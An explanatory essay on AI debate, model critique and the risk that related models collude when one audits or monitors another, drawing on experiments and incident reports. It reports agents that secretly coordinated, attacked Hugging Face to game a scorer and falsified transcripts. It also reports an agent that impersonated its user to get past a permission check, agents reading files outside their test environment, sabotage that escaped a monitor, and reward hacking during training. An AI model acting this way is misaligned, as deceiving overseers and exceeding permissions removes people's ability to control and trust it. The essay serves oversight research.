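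Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine, so the first debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture and revealed a few pixels to a simple image classifier acting as judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The players were search programs that could consult the judge as often as they liked, so the result is weak evidence about trained models. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could only reveal pixels that contained part of the digit. An honest player couldn't prove that a picture was not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, so a debater that knows the truth may still lose if the rules keep it from showing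 the evidence.

### Where a shared origin matters

Debate exposes an error only if all of these hold:

- At least one debater can find the error.
- That debater gains by pointing it out.
- The judge can tell a valid objection from a false one.
- Training rewards honest answers and valid objections more than tricks that win debates.

Debate can expose an error only if one debater can find it, which is less likely when both are copies of the same model. The copies have the same knowledge, so a fact missing from one is missing from both. They may still notice different things because they have different roles and a model's output varies between attempts.

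The incentive to point out an error comes from the rules, so it doesn't depend on whether the debaters are related. (That assumes the copies don't find a way to deceive the judge together, which is a separate problem.)

Irving and colleagues worried that both debaters might accept a premise that a human judge rejects. If the judge is from the same model family as the debaters, all three may accept the same false premise, and then even a correct objection can fail.

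Copies also have advantages. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both debaters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which is simplest when both have the same weights. This access would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though perhaps not to prove to the judge. It wouldn't help with an honest mistake, since the activations would contain no sign of a lie.

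Using copies of the same model as debaters also reduces favouritism. A Claude judge that prefers Claude's style might favour Claude in a debate against GPT, but that preference gives neither side an advantage when both debaters are Claude.

### When both copies accept a false premise

Suppose the function with the unguarded memory reservation will run on a small controller that holds sizes in 32 bits. The function is unsafe there, but both copies assume 64 bits, which would make it safe in practice.

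If both copies miss a bug and each chooses its own answer, both say "safe", so they have nothing to argue about and the judge approves the buggy code. Irving and colleagues let debaters give the same answer so that neither has to defend a lie. But then no one has to look for arguments against an answer that both accept.

Now suppose the developer assigns one copy to argue that the function is unsafe. What happens next depends on what the copy and the judge can find out:

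| What they can find out | What the assigned opponent can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the controller uses 32 bits but hadn't considered it | Recall the fact while searching for an objection | The judge hears about the bug |
| The model doesn't know, but the judge has the controller's manual | Demand proof that sizes have 64 bits | The judge can look it up and find the bug |
| The model doesn't know, and the judge also assumes 64 bits | Demand proof, without success | The bug gets through |

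In the case with the manual, the opponent exposes an error without having detected it. An assigned opponent can attack a premise that the model would normally accept, because it is rewarded for winning rather than for sincerity. But the judge needs some way to check the attack. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, where debating the result is useless if the coin stays hidden.

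When neither the debaters nor the judge has the relevant fact, the judge's verdict can be wrong, and training on such verdicts can make the opponent a worse critic too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge from the same model family accepts the challenge to the 64-bit assumption in 5% of debates and a complaint about a missing error message in 30%. Training will push the opponent towards the complaint about the error message, and it may eventually stop challenging the 64-bit assumption, which was the only correct objection.

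An opponent from an unrelated model family might get the controller's word size right. But it would often make the same assumption, because unrelated models also share most of their misses.

### Critique without the rest of the debate

Critique is a simpler arrangement in which one model answers, another writes its objections once, and the judge reads both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two early examples. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar benefit for model-written code, using a critic called CriticGPT. In both cases, critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

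Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote text that was harder to criticize. A model family's attackers and detectors may therefore improve together, so a stronger model won't necessarily catch more of its own errors.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge. One instance of a model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second instance, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

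Each F1 figure below is the mean of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Elasky and colleagues also scored how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself, instead of just summarizing what the debaters had said. The last two columns give these shares.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
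|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more reliable figure. Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

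According to Elasky and colleagues, critique succeeds when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would be enough. The researchers also drew this pattern from the same five pairings it is meant to explain, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

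A simple difference in ability doesn't explain the results. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and its judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 52%, but the critic didn't help. The critic did help with the larger Qwen pair, whose scores were closer, at 74% and 65%.

One critique provided nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge in each successful pairing gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second advocate for the proposer didn't produce the same gain on the code problems, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

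These results show that a copy of a model can catch some of that model's errors. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and as verifiers they judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A verifier that approved every solution would be correct about as often as the model solves problems, so the verifiers must have recognized some wrong solutions.

But when the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles. This would happen if the critic and proposer shared a blind spot, but also if the critic were generally lenient. In the successful pairings, the judge's F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge probably often missed the same flaws as the critic.

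In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was always the same model as the proposer, and the judge always came from the same family, so we can't tell whether an unrelated critic would have caught more errors. The experiment also wasn't a full test of the debate game, because the critic could agree with the proposer and received no reward for winning.

### Can a debate correct the judge?

Even if a copy finds the error, it still has to convince the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy had to defend the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of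 up to 100 words each.

The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose them so that about half started with the wrong general view of their topic. In the main debate experiment, each person picked a statement, read the debate and then picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, where a single model argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

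This supports the idea that a debate can correct people's errors, but the effect is less certain than the title suggests. The percentages imply that the debate experiment had 92 judges, and that 15 more of them were right after the debate than before. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

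The language models judged the same kind of debate. The table shows a selection of those that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Same family as the debaters? | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 91.8% | 91.3% |
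| Gemma 3 4B | No | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma got significantly worse. The title's contrast between people and models refers to how much they improved. All the commercial models were still right far more often than the people. These models had probably seen the facts in training, so a debate could add little.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the same model family as the debaters, and its accuracy fell more than that of any other commercial model. This is weak evidence that the shared family caused the fall, because the fall was not statistically significant and there was only one related judge. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit. Its accuracy also fell, from 84.4% to 76.6%, when a single Opus 4.5 consultant argued for one statement, so the problem wasn't specific to debate.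 Favouritism towards Claude can't easily explain the fall in the debates, because Claude was arguing on both sides.

In another version, the researchers prompted half of the model judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The difference could come from how strictly each model follows instructions, since the prompts told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons.

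None of these results covers the case where neither copy knows the relevant fact. One copy always had to defend the true statement, and Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the topics.

### Training two copies against each other

The experiments above used already trained models, but the original proposal was to train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran an early test of this by training a Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about a reading-comprehension text. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, none of the other forms of oversight they tested produced a significant improvement of this kind.

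Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to solve hard maths problems, as the proposer, and to criticize its own solutions, as the critic. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted a solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

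When the researchers trained the model without a critic, its accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model was learning to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
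|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. The more useful result is probably that accuracy didn't fall again, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

But debate training can also teach models to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic soon won almost every debate, and training worked only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. They now think debate training will by default lead models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer's solutions improved even though the critic learned to win with false objections. Because a proposer can improve even when its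 critic is unreliable, a developer who wants to reuse the critic as a detector would have to test it separately.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with the true answers to see what limited it. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. This model therefore had less difficulty recognizing its own mistakes than getting a weaker model from the same family to accept its assessment.

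As in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, all the models came from one family. In preliminary runs with a separate critic that didn't learn, debate training did no better than training without a critic. This may be because a critic works better when it shares the proposer's weights, or because the separate critic couldn't adapt as the proposer changed.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment found less benefit from improving the critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), they imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. The proposer and critic were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was an unrelated Qwen model. On coding problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear further difference.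 The main test used only 28 questions, and selecting from existing outputs can't produce the new behaviour that long training can. The result still shows that a copy's critique can help a judge from another family.

Letting a model judge its own answers could save a developer effort, but it leaves no separate party to object to them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model against its own verdicts, without a reference answer, made its answers more convincing but not more correct.

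### Juries for judges with systematic errors

A judge's random mistakes will sometimes favour the wrong debater, but neither side can plan for them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards the points on which the judge is predictably wrong. This can work even if neither debater knows more than the other.

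In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how easily style can sway human judges. They wrote debates about detective stories with a known culprit, then changed one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to trust technical language. The 369 participants shifted towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only changes that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical change would probably have less effect, although training would select successful tactics in a similar way.

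Voudouris proposes replacing single judges with juries of people. Whether a jury helps depends on how often its members are wrong about the point in dispute. The table assumes that jurors decide independently and that the majority wins.

| Chance that each judge is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of seven is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

A larger jury makes fewer mistakes if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes the wrong verdict more likely on points where most judges share a bias. A debater that can choose what to dispute gains by steering towards such points. A jury therefore has to combine judges with different biases, and adding more judges of the same kind may not help.

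Experiments with language models fit this argument. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member jury drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, apparently because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Two of that jury's three members came from Microsoft's Phi family, but all ten juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, so the choice of members made little difference.

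Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Combining people's individual answers by vote gave 62.5% accuracy after a debate, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

For the model juries, the researchers again used prompts to give some judges true beliefs and others false ones, with either the true or the false side holding a majority of one. The accuracy of juries made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1% after they discussed the debate, which was not a significant change. Juries of seven that mixed Claude, GPT and Gemini models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing a jury from three to seven members did not significantly change its final accuracy.

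The mixed juries may have done better because judges in the minority were more likely to keep a correct answer and to give up a wrong one during discussion. In the mixed juries, these judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% and 8.6% in the seven-member Claude juries.

However, the mixed juries had demographic personas that the Claude juries lacked, and their models were more accurate from the start. Either difference could have contributed to the result. Carro and colleagues didn't test simple voting in mixed juries, although voting had worked at least as well as discussion for people and for juries of Claude copies.

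## Could related models collude, and would a developer's own tests show it?

In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other before a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. Debate would expose nothing if the copies worked together to mislead the judge. Any check by a related model has the same weakness. Collusion is hard to identify because a shared blind spot or simple leniency can also produce a wrong approval.

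### What collusion requires

Suppose one copy of a model deliberately writes the function with the unguarded memory reservation, and a second copy approves it. This is collusion only if three things are true:

- Both copies favour an outcome that the review is supposed to prevent.
- The reviewer can recognize its partner's code, or the copies can predict each other's choices well enough to coordinate.
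- At least one of them acts on this to defeat the check, for example by approving a flaw that the reviewer has noticed.

A reviewer with a blind spot doesn't meet the last condition, because it never detected the flaw. A reviewer biased toward its own family's style may recognize the code and judge it leniently, but it shares no goal with the writer. A high miss rate on related models' work is therefore not enough to show collusion. There is some evidence for each condition separately, but much less for all three together.

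### Subliminal learning

Two models could come to share an aim through training. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. Their basic experiment has three steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example with the instruction "You are obsessed with cats". This model is the teacher.
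2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982". The researchers remove any answers that refer to the trait.
3. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.

When the researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example reply. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. They also showed that a teacher could pass on a general tendency to give harmful answers.

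In their experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the student's starting weights and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's, with $\delta$ small. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how much each weight affects each output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^T J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

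$\delta^T(\eta J^T J \delta) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \geq 0$

The result is never negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the weights that changed the teacher's number sequences also made it love cats, the student may learn to love them too. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, because it covers all the weights together, not any single trait. It also fails for a student with different starting weights, whose outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

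The later paper *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between teacher and student models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. These were base models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so the result may not apply to commercial chatbots. But it means that a detector from another family isn't necessarily immune to picking up an attacker's traits.

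Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it does, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA wasn't necessary. The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced it reliably overall, but one model, Ministral, didn't show it at all.

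Filtering the data seems to weaken the effect but not eliminate it. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) trained student models on numbers from teacher models that preferred either ravens or snails. Banning a wide range of visible features in the numbers cut the difference between the students to 26% of its original size. When the researchers instead disabled the parts of the teacher that wrote the trait into its output, about half of the effect remained.

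A developer who checks the student for the teacher's trait could also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student whose teacher favoured one option sometimes became more likely to choose a similar one. Traits can also last through several rounds of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student taught the next, and found that when the first student picked up the trait, it faded only slowly in later students.

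These findings matter for detectors because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. A detector trained on the attacker's answers could pick up one of the attacker's dispositions even if every answer looked harmless. But the experiments mostly measured stated preferences such as favourite animals and didn't test whether students miss more of their teachers' attacks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that many of these experiments can't distinguish a student that has learned to prefer owls from one that is just more inclined to mention them.

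Two models can share a real preference without having agreed to cooperate, because the developer's training run transfers the trait and neither model has to know that the other exists. A detector that loves cats has no reason to approve malware written by another model that loves cats. For subliminal learning to produce collusion, the trait would have to be a willingness to let the partner's attacks through, and the detector would still have to recognize its partner.

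Backdoors come closest to meeting those conditions. A backdoor makes a model behave differently when it sees a particular trigger, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which a teacher model passed one on to its student model. If a detector inherited a backdoor that made it approve any code containing the trigger, the attacker could use the trigger to get past it. But someone would have to create the backdoor, and a detector that approves the code automatically may be defective rather than colluding.

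### Agents that worked together without permission

The strongest evidence that copies of a model can form a common plan comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but some found a way to exchange messages.

METR, which evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

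Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents clearly shared the aim of finding a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They divided the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. The agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

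The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they believed a model would read them to check whether the tasks had been solved legitimately. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

METR's investigation didn't test a detector, so it can't show whether a model assigned to watch these agents would have joined them. The agents had similar tasks and faced the same scorer, which gave them a reason to cooperate whether or not they were related. A detector normally has different instructions and nothing obvious to gain from helping. OpenAI had launched agents based on several of its own models but none from other developers, so we can't tell how much the cooperation depended on shared origin. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered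 the plan malicious.

Anthropic has seen copies of Claude coordinate and divide up a job when it told them to. It compared a "swarm" of Claude agents that worked together to find software vulnerabilities with agents that searched independently. The agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, and the two groups found only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

METR now wants investigations of serious incidents to ask whether different instances of a model colluded, according to The Decoder.

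### Recognizing or predicting a partner

The agents in the OpenAI incident could identify themselves to each other. A reviewer that gets a finished patch usually has no message saying which model wrote it, and most models are poor at recognizing their own writing. But a developer may reveal the author. In the tests described earlier, a few Claude models were slightly more lenient when a prompt named Claude as the author, and Anthropic calls this a "collusion risk". The leniency meets the recognition condition, but it could be only favouritism, since nothing suggests that the grader and the author were pursuing the same outcome.

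Copies might also coordinate without recognizing each other, if each can predict the other's choice. Suppose a model has to pick a secret signal and would choose "blue" with probability 0.6, "seven" with probability 0.3 and "river" with probability 0.1. Two copies that have never communicated would pick the same signal 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Two models that favoured different words would match much less often.

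One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that a model's choices can be this predictable. Anthropic asked models to take a specified action only 1% of the time, to see whether a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. In one version, the model had to generate a random string and use it to decide whether to act. Most of Mythos 5.1's strings were close variations on a single template. A copy with this information could predict roughly what another copy would write, though Anthropic didn't test whether any model uses such information.

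A model would also need a reason to act on the prediction. It might reason, "If I approve my copy's work, my copy will probably approve mine." A model that considers only what its actions cause would reject this, because approving the work doesn't cause the copy to do anything. Anthropic's audit scores how consistently its models reason this way, and Mythos 5.1 was in line with earlier models. That makes a sudden change unlikely, but it doesn't show how a model would behave as a reviewer.

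There is also a small piece of evidence that copies don't automatically help each other. During internal use at Anthropic, a Claude Fable 5.1 agent (Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1) wanted a helper agent to post a code review. The helper refused because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another helper and pretended to be the user, but an automatic permission check blocked the attempt. If the helper was another Claude model, as seems likely, Fable 5.1 tried deception because a related model wouldn't cooperate.

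### Does diversity prevent collusion?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can use very capable AI systems to check one another without having to trust any of them. Collusion gets harder as the systems differ more in their knowledge, abilities and roles. Developers can make it harder still by limiting what the systems remember and communicate, and by rewarding each one for exposing the others' mistakes, because a conspiracy would then need the cooperation of every system that could report it.

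The benefit of using several detectors depends on how independently they decide. Suppose five detectors review an attack, and each has a 50% chance of joining the attacker. If they decide independently, all five join about 3% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all five join 50% of the time, so the four extra detectors add no protection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected plans of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about one another's code and act as a single agent, even if developers tried to set them against each other. On this view, differences in training only delay collusion. Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether very different systems could reach an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.

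Neither the OpenAI incident nor the experiments with current models settles this question. A more immediate objection to Drexler's argument is that separately trained models may not be very diverse. The correlations reported earlier show that models from different developers already make many of the same mistakes. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, though shared mistakes don't imply shared aims. The argument also offers little protection to a developer that uses its own models in every role.

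### An audit by relatives

Anthropic came close to doing this in its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it published in September 2026. The main alignment test was an automated audit in which one model, the investigator, put Mythos 5.1 in simulated situations and another, the judge, scored its behavior. The investigator could write instructions, play the user, invent tool results and restart the conversation. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The judge scored every session on several dozen qualities, such as deception and cooperation with misuse.

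Related models did most of the work in the audit and in several other parts of the assessment:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Target of the audit | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Investigators | Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards |
| Judge | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Rater of cheating during training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Monitor in sabotage tests | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reviewer of the draft assessment | Claude Mythos 5 |

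Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of the audit. Scenarios may differ from real use, and flaws in the simulated computers may reveal that it is a test. The audit also has limited coverage of very long sessions, groups of agents, languages other than English, subtle misbehaviour after a user has bypassed the model's safeguards, and impossible tasks. Anthropic presents the list as incomplete, and it leaves out the fact that the investigator, target and judge are related.

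This omission matters because running many sessions protects against only some kinds of error. Suppose Mythos 5.1 misbehaves in ten sessions and the judge has a 20% chance of missing each case. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in ten million. But if there is a 20% chance that the judge can't detect this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of missing all ten is at least 20%, and running more sessions with the same judge won't bring it below that.

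A related investigator might also fail to test for a kind of misbehaviour that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 treats as wrong, which would leave the judge with no examples of it to score. The handwritten scenarios reduce this risk because people chose most of the situations to explore, but the investigator still determines how to explore them.

A model that wanted to protect its successor would also find it easy to recognize. The investigator has a library that includes information about how Anthropic uses Claude models, and some of the sessions ran inside Claude Code, so the model probably wouldn't have to identify its successor by style. Anthropic does score whether the target helps another AI instance steal its weights or undermine a safety measure, but the investigator writes that instance's request, so this tests the target's willingness to collude, not the judge's.

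The audit rated Mythos 5 as more misaligned than both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic used Mythos 5 to judge all three, this suggests that the model wasn't strongly biased in its own favour. It could still have favoured all Claude models equally, which would lower every score without changing their order. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and such a bias would distort those comparisons less than it would distort a claim that a model is safe.

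Anthropic had already used related models to audit Claude Opus 4.8. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards. Opus 4.7 also summarized training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Critics objected that agreement between such similar models may show only that they are consistent, not that they are right. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's biases could have affected some of the scores, but cited its label tests as evidence that favouritism wasn't a major influence.

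Label tests can't answer this objection. If the judge overlooks a deceptive action, it might give the transcript 8 out of 10 whether the label names Claude or another model, and the measured bias would be zero. A judge that ignored the label and recognized a relative from its behaviour would also pass the test.

### A Claude monitor against Claude attackers

Anthropic's sabotage tests come closer to a case where one model attacks and a related model has to detect the attack. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. The agents were Claude models, and the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 with the prompt Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

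Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. The agent often failed to complete the side task at all, so the monitor didn't necessarily catch the rest.

Anthropic's results on LinuxArena, a more realistic test, allow an estimate of the monitor's miss rate. In the setting where Mythos 5.1 was most successful, it completed the side task in about half of its attempts and completed it undetected in about 22%. The monitor therefore missed more than 40% of the completed sabotage. Anthropic had searched for prompts that helped the agent escape this monitor, so the miss rate should be lower for an agent that isn't trying as hard to escape it.

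The monitor missed many cases, but this isn't evidence of collusion. The agent was following instructions to hide its actions, and nothing in the results suggests that the monitor detected the sabotage without reporting it. We also can't tell whether an unrelated monitor would have caught more. To find out, Anthropic would need to test attackers from several model families against monitors from each of those families.

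A test for collusion would need a further step. Researchers could take the sabotage that the Claude monitor missed, remove any clues to its author and any possible signals, and give it back to the same monitor. If the monitor still missed it, a blind spot would be more likely than collusion. If the monitor caught it, researchers would then check whether it had noticed the sabotage the first time and chosen not to report it. Its internal activations might show this even if its written reasoning didn't.

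### People, outside testers and rival models

Human review can catch what related models miss, as it did during the training of Mythos 5.1. People reading transcripts noticed that some training tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic then found that around half of its tasks involving computer use rewarded cheating or made it possible. Its earlier checks had missed some of these problems because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes. This lack of ability seems to have mattered more than the models' relation to Mythos 5.1.

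People can read only a small part of the evidence, though. Anthropic's experts reviewed hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts the assessment generated. If they read 300 at random and one in 1,000 contained a certain kind of misbehaviour, they would have about a 26% chance of seeing it. They can improve these odds by choosing suspicious transcripts, but if a related model decides which ones look suspicious, its blind spots will affect what people read.

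Very rare behaviour is hard for any kind of reviewer to catch. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a sample of 4,100 sessions has a 66% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Anthropic considers this an unavoidable limit of behavioural tests.

One of Anthropic's outside testing partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of several thousand trials. A further search showed that the older Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed both this and some recent, more serious incidents. The different environment used in the partner's test may explain the discovery better than the partner's independence from the Claude family.

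An outside investigator may also depend on related models. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse from the OpenAI incident and delegated much of the work to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the investigators repeatedly asked OpenAI for more capacity, until they could process 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI also provided about $400,000 in free credits for the work. The models that read the transcripts were therefore probably OpenAI's, like the agents under investigation, and may have shared some of those agents' blind spots even though METR is independent of OpenAI.

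A target model's internal activations give a judge evidence that doesn't depend on what the target writes. Anthropic used a tool that translates Mythos 5.1's activations into ordinary language, and found cases where the model seemed to represent internally that it had invented a result. But a Claude-based investigator interpreted the translations, and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed them, so the method still relied on models related to the target.

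A good audit result may also have nothing to do with the judge, because a target that behaves well when it recognizes the audit leaves even an honest, unrelated judge with nothing to find. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reported that internal signs of knowing about a test had affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

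Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of its alignment assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but noted that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps staff had identified. The published review doesn't mention that the auditors were related to the target. It ends by noting that Mythos 5 is a different model from the ones under assessment, though Mythos 5 had been the judge in the audit it was reviewing. Anthropic describes the review as experimental, and it is probably more useful for finding omissions than as independent support for the assessment.

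The most direct way to test whether the models' relatedness affects the scores would be to have a rival's model score the same transcripts as a second judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues did something similar in their child-safety benchmark, where removing Claude from the panel barely affected the ranking. If Anthropic doesn't want to send a competitor sessions that contain its internal code, it could share only transcripts from its set of about 720 conversation-only scenarios, or run a model with public weights on its own computers.

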